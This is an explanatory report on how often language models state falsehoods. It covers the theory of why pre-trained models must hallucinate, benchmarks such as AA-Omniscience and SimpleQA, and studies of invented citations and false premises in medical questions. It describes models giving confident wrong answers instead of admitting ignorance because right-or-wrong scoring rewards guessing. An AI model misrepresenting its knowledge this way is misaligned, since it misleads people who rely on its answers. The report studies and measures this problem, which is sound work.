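A more serious limit is that the test relies on Wikipedia, which covers relatively prominent facts that developers are especially likely to include in training data. The test's nine topics include history but not medicine. Its results may not apply to unusual drug interactions or the exam rules of the Jin dynasty, where the main problem may still be that models haven't stored the facts.

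### Facts that never reached the model

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) explains why pre-training leads a model to make statements about facts it has never seen. The argument uses the Good–Turing estimate, an old statistical method based on the idea that having many names appear only once in a sample suggests there are many more names outside it. Suppose a training set contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Two people appear three times each, one appears twice, and two appear once each. The two statements about people who appear only once make up 20% of the sample, so the method estimates that about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people not in the sample.

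Pre-training teaches the model to give each kind of statement roughly the probability it has in real text. A model that only repeated the ten statements would give zero probability to the 20% about new people, which the training objective penalizes heavily. About 20% of a well-trained model's birthday statements are therefore about people outside the sample. The model has no information about their birthdays, so each date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, and nearly all of these statements will be false.

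The facts that appear once therefore indicate how much the model has not seen, but they aren't necessarily the facts it gets wrong. The model could memorize both birthdays that appear once and still produce false statements at this rate.

The proof requires several assumptions:

- The training documents are independent samples from a source that doesn't change.
- Each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, and all of these facts are true.
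- Far more false statements of this kind are possible than true ones.
- The training data give no reason to think one unseen statement much likelier to be true than another. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for sums, which follow rules.
- The model is calibrated, so that the probabilities it assigns match how often statements occur in real text.

Real training data contain errors and duplicates, but Kalai and Vempala assumed ideal conditions to show that a model would produce falsehoods even if it were trained only on true statements.

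Their first version covered only text that a model generates without a question. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues extended the result to questions and to training data that include "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

In this formula, s is the share of training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, m is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, N is the number of training examples, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, m is 364. If N is 100 million and s is 20%, the floor for a calibrated model is 0.200 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.180, or 18%. With one million examples, it drops to about 8%, and with the ten statements above, the formula gives no guarantee.

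The floor also disappears if δ is large. Pre-training keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss just by rescaling some of its probabilities. Later training can increase δ. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training but less so after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores or ratings of its answers. The theorem therefore applies to the model before this later training and doesn't directly predict a finished chatbot's error rate.

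The formula comes from a more general result, which uses the model's probabilities to classify answers as valid or invalid. This classifier labels an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/m, where m is the number of wrong answers. The model's error rate must then be at least about twice the classifier's. If a person's birthday was not in the training data, the model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below 1/364, so the classifier labels every date invalid, including the right one. On a test with equal numbers of true and false birthdays, it is wrong half the time. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, or 99.5%, very close to the actual rate of 364 in 365.

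The 20% in these examples is hypothetical, and the actual size of the floor depends on the kind of fact. Standard drug doses and the dates of major treaties appear in many documents, so the theory sets little or no floor for them. A burial record that only one website has transcribed is more likely to have one. Kalai and colleagues (2026) cite later experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the link between errors, one-off facts and calibration.

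This explanation doesn't cover some well-known confabulations. Most books and articles appear several times in the training data, in reference lists and on their authors' web pages, so by this theory models should seldom invent references, but they often do. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as a cause, and the 2026 paper adds that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The theory also doesn't explain the recall failures in WikiProfile, because in those cases the model could produce the fact from its original passage.

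### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know" whenever it lacks a fact, but most of the tests developers use to judge their models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" could get 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer with invented details could get 5 or 6.

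Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. The model o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini is better on accuracy alone, but it gave more than three times as many false answers. When Kalai and colleagues told both models always to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. GPT-5-mini gained about 6 points by answering another 62% of the questions, so only about one in ten of the added guesses was right, and most of its earlier refusals had been justified.

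The proposed remedy is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the question. When a right answer earns 1 point, a penalty of k points makes guessing worthwhile only above a confidence of k/(1 + k). A developer who wants answers only above a confidence of t can therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

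At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. If the model is 60% confident in an answer, its expected score for giving it is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should decline and score 0. Kalai and colleagues misprinted this penalty as 2 in 2025, which would set the threshold at about 67%. They gave the correct figure in 2026.

| Confidence required (t) | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
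|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT and India's medical school entrance exam, have also used penalties to discourage guessing.

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring affects which methods look worthwhile. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the method raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

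When the question stated how errors and refusals would be scored, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty, including zero, where the model had to choose the better of its two answers. Without the method, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. Stating the scoring therefore doesn't by itself make a model cautious enough.

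The experiment shows that accuracy scores can make a useful safeguard look harmful, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scores. Measuring this would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and comparing how often they invent details.

### Objections to the theory

*Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 framework defines a "fact" as any statement that can appear in the source of the training data. If a model trains only on Wikipedia, any statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain counts as a hallucination, even if it is true. The framework could therefore count a correct new inference as an error.

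The objection to the definition is fair, but it matters little for birthdays because a made-up date is almost always false. Kalai and colleagues' 2025 version also avoids most of the problem by separating valid statements from errors without requiring that every valid statement could appear in the training source.

A second weakness is the assumption that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than another. Kalai and Vempala have a version that assumes less, but its guarantee is useful only if the ratio of false statements to true ones is far larger than the number of training documents. Citations might meet this condition because the number of plausible titles and author lists is enormous, but birthdays don't, since there are only 364 false dates for each true one.

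Kalai and colleagues argue that the theory makes confabulation inevitable only for calibrated models fresh from pre-training, not for all models, as some have read it. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never confabulate. It would also be far less useful than a chatbot, so the practical question is how many right answers would be lost in avoiding wrong ones.

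Kalai and colleagues argue that greater accuracy can't completely solve the problem without a change in scoring, because some questions have no available answer, such as the birthday of someone who never made it public. Search doesn't completely solve it either, since accuracy scores still reward a guess when the search finds nothing.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stated penalties are somewhat artificial, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before it answers. Grading answers only as right, wrong or declined also leaves out useful partial answers. A model's answer could give the month a treaty was signed and mark the day as unknown, but a test that demands the full date may give it no credit.

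## How often models answer wrongly when they could decline

AA-Omniscience, a closed-book test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, deducts a point for each wrong answer but nothing for "I don't know". In November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong. On the leaderboard at the start of November 2026, the most accurate model still gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, while the most cautious gave no more than about 4.

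### How the questions are made and marked

An automated agent built on GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, each with a single short answer such as a name, date or number. The agent rewrote or dropped unclear questions. For example, an early draft of one question was about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have addressed it, so the final version specifies the Privy Council case decided in 2020. The agent also tried the questions on models from several companies, and Jackson and colleagues used the results to keep the test hard.

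The questions cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. One question asks how many arteries cross the pelvic brim to enter the lesser pelvis in adult men. Another asks who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in the philosophy of knowledge. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from the US and UK.

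The model is instructed to give only the answer, and to say clearly if it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. The instructions don't specify how many points are deducted for an error, although Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty. The model therefore has to determine how confident it should be before answering.

A second model marks the answers. If a model replies that it doesn't know who proposed the fake barn thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, this counts as declining, even though Ginet is correct. An answer counts as wrong if it says that the farm in a 1963 Arkansas court case was in Polk County, when it was in Faulkner County. That is a typical confabulation, but not every wrong answer is one, since a model also loses a point for giving a software version as "1.5" when the answer key has "1.5.0".

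In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to GPT-5.6 Luna to mark answers and reported that most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. Scores on AA-Omniscience alone may have moved more. Claude Fable 5 scored 40 in June (Artificial Analysis, 2026), but its accuracy and hallucination rate from September give a score of about 43.

In October 2026 the company also replaced the question set. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and "saturated" questions, which had become too easy to distinguish between models. It added new questions and corrected others that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new set, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model got worse.

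### Right and wrong answers per 100 questions

The hallucination rate excludes questions a model answered correctly, so the table converts the published figures into answers per 100 questions. GPT-5, for example, got 39 right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about 49 of the remaining 61 wrongly. Where only the accuracy and net score are available, the number of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score.

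| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong / (right + wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | 58% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 46% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81% | 56% |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 53 | 40 | 7 | 85% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73% | 26% |
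| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.1 | 48 or fewer | 2 to 4 | about 50 or more | 4% | 4% or more |

The first four rows come from the launch in November 2025, when Jackson and colleagues announced that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. Within days, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro. The model was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 but gave just as many wrong answers, because it hardly ever declined to answer.

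The last three rows use the Artificial Analysis board. Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply an accuracy of about 59%. Gemini 4 Argon isn't in the top three for accuracy or net score, so its net score can't be above 46. Combined with its hallucination rate of 4%, this means its accuracy is at most about 48%.

Fable 5.1 and Carbon closely resemble the hypothetical Models A and B used earlier to compare scoring rules. Out of every 100 questions, Fable answers about nine more correctly than Carbon and about 17 more incorrectly. Argon declines more often than Carbon, probably on about half of the questions or more, and makes almost no errors.

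The hallucination rate is a poor guide to how far to trust an answer that a model does give. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at the launch, 26%, compared with 81% for GPT-5, because it declined most of the questions it couldn't answer. But it answered so few questions correctly that 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, slightly more than GPT-5's 56%.

### Two ways to improve

Anthropic's and Google's best scores have improved in different ways. On the same version of the test, Anthropic's leading model went from 36 right answers to 67 in less than a year, while its wrong answers fell only from 31 to 24. Nearly all of its progress came from knowing more. Google's leading model went from 40 wrong answers to 5, while its right answers rose only from 53 to 59. Google's two scores come from different versions of the test, and the later version is harder for most models, so the six-point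 rise probably understates how much knowledge Google's models gained. But the change of questions can't explain why Carbon declines so much more often than Gemini 3 Pro did.

A company can also make its model decline less often without improving its net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for Fable 5. Its hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Per 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones, so the net score stayed the same.

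A model's net score can improve while its hallucination rate gets worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher on AA-Omniscience than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6 Astra, improved on its predecessor mostly by being more cautious. Its hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92%, while its accuracy rose only modestly, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

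Kalai and colleagues blame scoring rules for models' habit of guessing. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination. A model that declined every question would get 5 of these 15 points, and one with GPT-5's original figures would get 4.9. Fable 5.1 gets about 8.4 and Carbon about 10.3. Developers who want a higher score on the index therefore have a reason to train models to decline, though accuracy still has the larger weight.

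### What the figures can be used for

The error rates apply to hard questions, because Artificial Analysis selects questions that are difficult for leading models and removes those that have become easy. Someone who asks for the usual adult dose of paracetamol, or the year the First World War began, should expect far fewer errors than 22 in 100. The figures are more relevant to a specialist who asks about an obscure point and can't tell from memory whether the answer is right.

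The way the questions were chosen may also exaggerate the progress since 2025. Jackson and colleagues chose them partly because the models of that time did badly on them. Some of those failures would have been bad luck, so a new model of the same ability would do slightly better because its own failures weren't used to pick the questions. This effect is probably small compared with the rise from 39 to 67 right answers, but its size is unknown.

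Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording of the questions, which GPT-5 wrote, may also favor GPT-5 and related models. Any such advantage didn't help GPT-5 much, since its net score was about −10.

Fable's score includes some answers from another Claude model, because Anthropic's safety system passes it some flagged questions. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 with this fallback switched on and recorded a switch in about 8% of tasks across its whole index, mostly on scientific questions, including some from AA-Omniscience. The board lists Fable 5.1 with a fallback too. The published figures describe the combination that users get, but they measure Fable's own recall less exactly if the second model knows less or declines at a different rate.

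### Health and humanities

No model led in every subject. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Grok 4 did best on health and on science, engineering and mathematics, Claude 4.1 Opus on the humanities and social sciences, law and software engineering, and GPT-5.1 on business. Weaker models' rankings also varied by subject. Grok 4 Fast, for example, came 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics.

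These rankings use the net score, so Grok's lead on health could come from knowing more medical facts, from declining more often when it didn't know them, or both. They also don't show whether models make more mistakes about medicine than about history. The published chart colours models from worst to best within each domain, so a model with green squares for both health and humanities beat its rivals in both, but its error rate could still be much higher in one of them.

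Outsiders can't easily measure this with the published questions either. The original public set had 600 questions across all 42 topics, and Jackson and colleagues warn that it is too small to give reliable results for a single domain. The humanities domain also includes social sciences, so even an exact score for it would not show how models do on history alone.

### Other short-question tests

Google's researchers have produced two similar tests. SimpleQA Verified (2025) is a corrected selection of 1,000 questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA. FACTS Parametric, one of four tests in FACTS (2025), asks trivia questions that models must answer without search. In late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified and 76.4% on FACTS Parametric. These scores are a year old, and today's models would probably do better.

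The same model got 53% right on AA-Omniscience in the same period. Its memory had not changed, so the gap of about 20 points comes from the questions and the scoring. SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric test the kind of fact that appears in an encyclopedia, while AA-Omniscience draws on professional sources such as statutes and technical manuals, whose facts appear in fewer documents.

SimpleQA Verified also penalizes wrong answers less than a net score does. Its main measure, the F1 score, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. This works out as

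F1 = 2 × right / (all questions + attempted questions)

Model A, with 68 right answers and 90 attempts out of 100, has an F1 score of 136/190, or 72%. Model B, with 58 right answers and 63 attempts, has 116/163, or 71%. The scores are almost equal, although Model A gives more than four times as many wrong answers and has a lower net score. Declining still helps a model's F1 score when its answer is very likely to be wrong, but models with similar scores on the leaderboard can differ greatly in how often they mislead people.

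### Errors in long answers

Most people ask chatbots for explanations, which can contain dozens of facts. Developers sometimes report an error rate for such answers when they release a model, but these figures can be hard to interpret. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's announcement to track changes in one of these figures. On 3 September 2026, the announcement first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Later that day the figure was 2%, and by the next evening it was 4.2% again. The rate for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back.

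OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version and the run, and that it had made the changes to give its best estimate. That is plausible, but a few points make a large difference when the rate is 4.2%. Astra cut the rate by about two-thirds according to the first pair of figures and by almost four-fifths according to the second. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that Astra's system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits the number of test items.

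Astra has a hallucination rate of 4.2% on OpenAI's test and 51% on AA-Omniscience. Both figures could be right, because AA-Omniscience uses unusually hard questions and calculates its rate only from those that a model failed to answer correctly. Astra hallucinates much less than Sol on both tests, which is better evidence of improvement than either result alone.

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of denominator can change the error rate. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, declines 40 and answers 60. Each answer makes 10 factual claims, for 600 in total. Twelve of the claims are false, and they occur in nine of the answers.

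| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per claim | 12 / 600 | 2% |
| Questions that got an answer with an error | 9 / 100 | 9% |
| Answers with at least one error | 9 / 60 | 15% |
| Hallucination rate as on AA-Omniscience | 9 / (9 + 40) | 18% |

All four figures describe the same responses. The rate per claim is the lowest, and a model can lower it further by adding safe statements, such as the fact that aspirin is a medicine. Adding 10 to each answer would halve the rate to 1% without removing any false claims. The rate also depends on how the marker divides sentences into claims, since "The Final Act of 9 June 1815" could be one claim or three.

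Many answers can contain an error even when the error rate per claim is low. If each claim has a probability q of being false, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With 20 claims per answer, 33% of answers contain an error if the rate per claim is 2%, and 58% do if it is 4.2%. In practice errors tend to cluster, because a model with little knowledge of a subject gets several details wrong at once. The true share of faulty answers would then be lower than the formula gives, with more errors in each.

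Even a correct conversion wouldn't make the tests equivalent. In a short-question test, the examiner chooses the fact and the model can only answer or decline. In a long answer, the model chooses which facts to mention. It can date a treaty only to "the summer of 1815", which would count as declining or as partly right if a question had asked for the day. A model can therefore be poor at recalling exact details and still write accurate essays. It can also recall details well on short questions but write inaccurate essays, if it adds details that nobody asked for.

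### When the question contains the falsehood

Every AA-Omniscience question has a right answer, but real questions sometimes rest on a mistake, and the only good response is to point it out. *Multi-model assurance analysis* (Omar et al., 2025) tested whether models do this, using 300 short patient cases that doctors had checked. Each case contained one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. A case might mention a raised level of a blood protein that doesn't exist. The researchers counted a hallucination when a model elaborated on the invented detail as though it were real.

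This happened in an average of 66% of cases across six models under the standard instructions. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average to 44%. The rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the models to always choose the most probable next word made no significant difference, so the errors didn't come from random variation in the output.

The models did better with a different prompt even though their stored knowledge was the same, so in many cases they could treat the detail as doubtful but didn't by default. People usually assume that a question makes sense, and models learn from text in which most questions do. Giving a polite, helpful answer on that assumption means supplying a meaning for the unfamiliar term.

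The rate of 66% is not comparable with the rates for ordinary questions, because every test case contained a false detail. If 1 in 200 real questions contained one, and a model accepted two-thirds of them, about 1 answer in 300 would be wrong for this reason. The risk is higher where false details are common, for example when a patient misremembers the name of a drug or a student takes a battle from a historical novel. The six models are also well over a year old, and newer ones that decline more readily may challenge false details more often. But a model could reliably decline to answer when it can't recall a fact and still accept false details from the user.

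An invented detail in the question is also a different problem from an invented detail in the answer. The request for a museum label about a Soviet industrial accident contained nothing false, and the model made up a dam burst, which better recall would help prevent. When a question mentions a non-existent blood test, there is nothing to recall, and the model has to infer from having no memory of the test that it probably isn't real. A careful doctor faces the same difficulty, since an unfamiliar test could be new or known by another name.

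### How people would do

Jackson and colleagues report no human scores for AA-Omniscience, so the test can't show whether experts answer wrongly less often than models when they could decline. The exams that doctors and students have taken alongside models can't show this either, because they were multiple-choice tests reported as the share of right answers, which doesn't distinguish an error from an admission of ignorance.

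If the test's 42 topics were equally large, a cardiologist who knew every answer in one topic and declined all other questions would get about 2 questions in 100 right and none wrong, for a net score of about 2. That would have beaten at least 33 of the 36 models in November 2025, most of which knew far more than the cardiologist but gave more wrong answers than right ones. It is still far below the 54 that Carbon now scores with its broader knowledge.

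It would be fairer to compare models with experts working within their own field, and that comparison could go either way. Specialists make mistakes and sometimes misjudge how sure they should be. The four gastroenterologists averaged 50.9% on questions from their own specialty, even with answer choices to help them, and they surely felt confident about some of the questions they got wrong.

The closest human comparison comes from quiz shows, where players can stay silent and lose money for a wrong response. Matthew Riggle, the *Jeopardy!* champion, was wrong on 11% of the clues he answered. Fable 5.1 is wrong on about 24% of the AA-Omniscience questions it answers and Carbon on about 7%, but those questions are much more specialized, and Riggle had to beat two other players to the buzzer. For a direct comparison, researchers could give cardiologists and historians the AA-Omniscience questions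 from their own fields, give them the same instruction to admit when they don't know, and count wrong answers separately from refusals.

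## Invented references and archival records

Researchers who test a model on facts usually have to write an answer key, but they can check references to published work against existing catalogues. A full reference tests whether the model knows the title, authors, journal and year, and often an identifier. The main identifiers are the DOI, a permanent code for an online publication, and the PubMed number, which marks an article in a large index of biomedical research. When models supply references from memory, many of the papers don't exist, and many references to real papers name the wrong authors.

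Failing to find a cited work is weaker evidence than finding it, because catalogues miss some works and an error in a title can hide a real paper. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026), researchers checked by hand 35 citations that their automatic search could not resolve and found that 16 were invented. Counting all unmatched citations as invented, or none of them, therefore gives the wrong total.

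Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, traces measurements of invented references back to Walters and Wilder, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics in 2023. They checked the 636 references by hand and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's did not exist. Linardon and colleagues later found that GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28 to 29% on conditions that fewer documents mention, such as body dysmorphic disorder.

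### Scoring a match against the catalogues

Naser's own study covers ten models, which produced 69,557 citations on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and artificial intelligence. The models could not search. A program looked up each citation in three catalogues (CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar) and scored how well it matched the records there:

score = 100 × (0.6 × title similarity + 0.2 × author overlap + 0.2 × year agreement)

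Title similarity is the number of distinct words that the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in both titles combined. A score of 80 or more is a "confirmed" match, and a score from 65 to 79 is a "probable" one. The main results count everything below 80 as a hallucination.

Suppose a model cites "Fabrication and errors in bibliographic references generated by ChatGPT" by Walters and Wilder, 2023. The real title is "Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT". The two titles share 8 of their 11 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.73. The table shows the scores for this citation and three variations, assuming half credit for one right author out of two and none for a wrong year.

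| Citation | Title | Authors | Year | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 43.6 | 20 | 20 | 83.6 | Confirmed |
| As above, but one author wrong | 43.6 | 10 | 20 | 73.6 | Probable |
| As above, but the year wrong | 43.6 | 20 | 0 | 63.6 | No match |
| Exact title and year, but both authors wrong | 60 | 0 | 20 | 80 | Confirmed |

The score combines whether a paper exists with how accurately the model cites it. A reference to a real paper can count as a hallucination because the year is wrong, and a reference with two invented authors can pass.

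The rates depend heavily on the cut-off. The table shows the share of citations that fell below each cut-off for seven of the ten models.

| Model | Below 80 | Below 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

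The lower cut-off seems to separate real papers from invented ones more accurately. Naser had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for 225 of the citations, 75 from each band. It classified all 75 confirmed matches as real, along with 71 of the probable ones and 8 of those below 65. If these proportions hold for the full set, about 17% of the 69,557 citations refer to papers that don't exist, compared with the 42% that scored below 80. Another language model made these judgments, so the 17% is only a rough estimate.

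Naser excluded the largest models and those that specialize in reasoning, so the results describe small and mid-sized models. Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell sharply from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from Haiku 3.5 to Haiku 4.5 at both cut-offs. The share of citations below 80 also differed by subject. It was 26.6% in artificial intelligence, whose papers are mostly free online, and 50.1% in structural engineering, where many journals require a subscription.

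### Why the overall rate is lower than its parts

When Naser's prompts asked for recent papers, 74.1% of the citations scored below 80, compared with 55.0% when they asked for the most important and influential papers. Both figures are higher than the overall 42%, which is impossible if the total contains only these two groups, because an average can't be lower than all of its parts.

Naser does not explain the discrepancy, but the prompts in the paper's appendix may account for it. Some gave the model a list of candidate papers and told it to choose five. Copying a title from a list requires no recall, and if the listed papers are real, nearly all of these citations will match. Such prompts seem to have produced two-fifths of each model's 1,515 responses. With 101 topics and three repetitions, requests for recent papers, requests for influential papers and a set of prompts without citations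 account for 303 responses each, which leaves 606 for the lists.

The rates fit this explanation. If citations from the lists almost always matched, and those from memory failed about 65% of the time, roughly a third of all citations must have come from the lists. The relevant hallucination rates for closed-book recall are therefore 55.0% for influential papers and 74.1% for recent ones, and the overall rates for each model are too low. However, these two rates count probable matches as hallucinations. Probable matches made up 58% of all citations that scored below 80. If that share was the same for both kinds of request, about 23% of the citations to influential papers and 31% of those to recent papers scored below 65.

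The appendix also undermines Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when someone asks for citations. Naser bases this on 3,030 responses to prompts without such a request, none of which contained formal citations. But these prompts explicitly told the models not to cite any papers, so the responses don't show how often models would volunteer a reference in an ordinary answer.

*ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 and 2026, including successive versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, on mathematics without internet access. The 2026 models cited far more sources and gave more invented references per response, even where the share of their citations that were fake did not rise. The researchers suspect that developers trained these models with search tools and rewarded them for citing sources. Such training may lead the models to produce citations even without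 the tools.

### Agreement between models and clues in the wording

Models that can't recall a real reference tend to invent different ones, just as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one birthday. Naser used this tendency to filter citations. Catalogue records matched 16.5% of the titles that only one model cited, 87.4% of those that two models cited and 95.6% of those that three or more cited. Repetition by a single model also helped, and this check works for other kinds of facts too. Of the citations that appeared in only one of three runs, 28.6% matched a record, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

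The lists of candidate papers probably inflate the 95.6%. Models that choose from the same list of real papers will often agree, and their choices will nearly always match real papers. Agreement may be a less reliable sign that a reference is real when the models recalled it from memory. Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models are related. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano shared 54% of the titles they produced between them, while most pairs shared 15 to 25%.

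Filtering by agreement also removes real papers that only one model recalls. The papers that remain are likely to be famous, because the models already tend to recall well-known work. Confirmed references had a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with a typical 50 to 100 in these fields.

Naser also trained a classifier to spot unmatched citations from their text alone, using 27 features such as the number of authors, the length of the title and the year. Its AUC is 0.876, which means that it rates a randomly chosen unmatched citation as more suspicious than a randomly chosen matched one 87.6% of the time. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. On citations from models that were not in its training data, the average AUC was 0.834, ranging from 0.672 for Kimi K2.5 to 0.916 for GPT-4o-mini.

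Unmatched citations tended to have fewer authors and more recent dates. Only 5% of them included "et al.", compared with 22% of the matched ones. Part of this difference could come from the candidate lists, if they shortened long author names to "et al." and the models copied it. The classifier would then be partly separating copied citations from recalled ones.

The classifier's accuracy of 79% is also too low for screening ordinary papers, in which invented references are rare. If it flags 79% of invented references and 21% of real ones, then among 1,000 references, 10 of them invented, it would flag about 8 invented references and 208 real ones.

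### Real papers with invented authors

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer test that includes larger models and checks separately whether a paper exists and whether its details are accurate. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it in full, including an identifier, without web search. A program searched four indexes for each title the models gave, and the researchers manually reviewed every close match.

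Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% gave a title that the search could not find. Another 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, and 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier. The models declined in the remaining 1.7%. For the five models released in 2026, the share of invented references was 35.3%.

| Model | Real paper with working identifier | Authors right, among these | Every field right, among all responses |
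|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |
| All 26 models | 30.9% | 51.7% | 14.9% |

Most of the remaining errors were in the author lists. When a reference led to a real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases and the year in 95.8%. Typically, the first author was correct and the rest were invented. This is probably because other texts often refer to a paper by its first author and "et al.", so that name appears far more often in a model's training data than the others.

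Models also have difficulty with identifiers, because they can't work out an arbitrary number from a paper's content. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested references for orthopaedic guidelines and found that 37% of the PubMed numbers were wrong, compared with 7% of the years. Only 7% of the 2,736 references were invented, but fewer than half were correct in every detail.

Claude Opus 4.8 invented references least often in the 26-model test, on 10.2% of requests, but it declined 52.1% of them. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented, compared with about 13% for Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined. Opus 4.8 must have declined many requests that another model could answer, so its refusals were poorly targeted.

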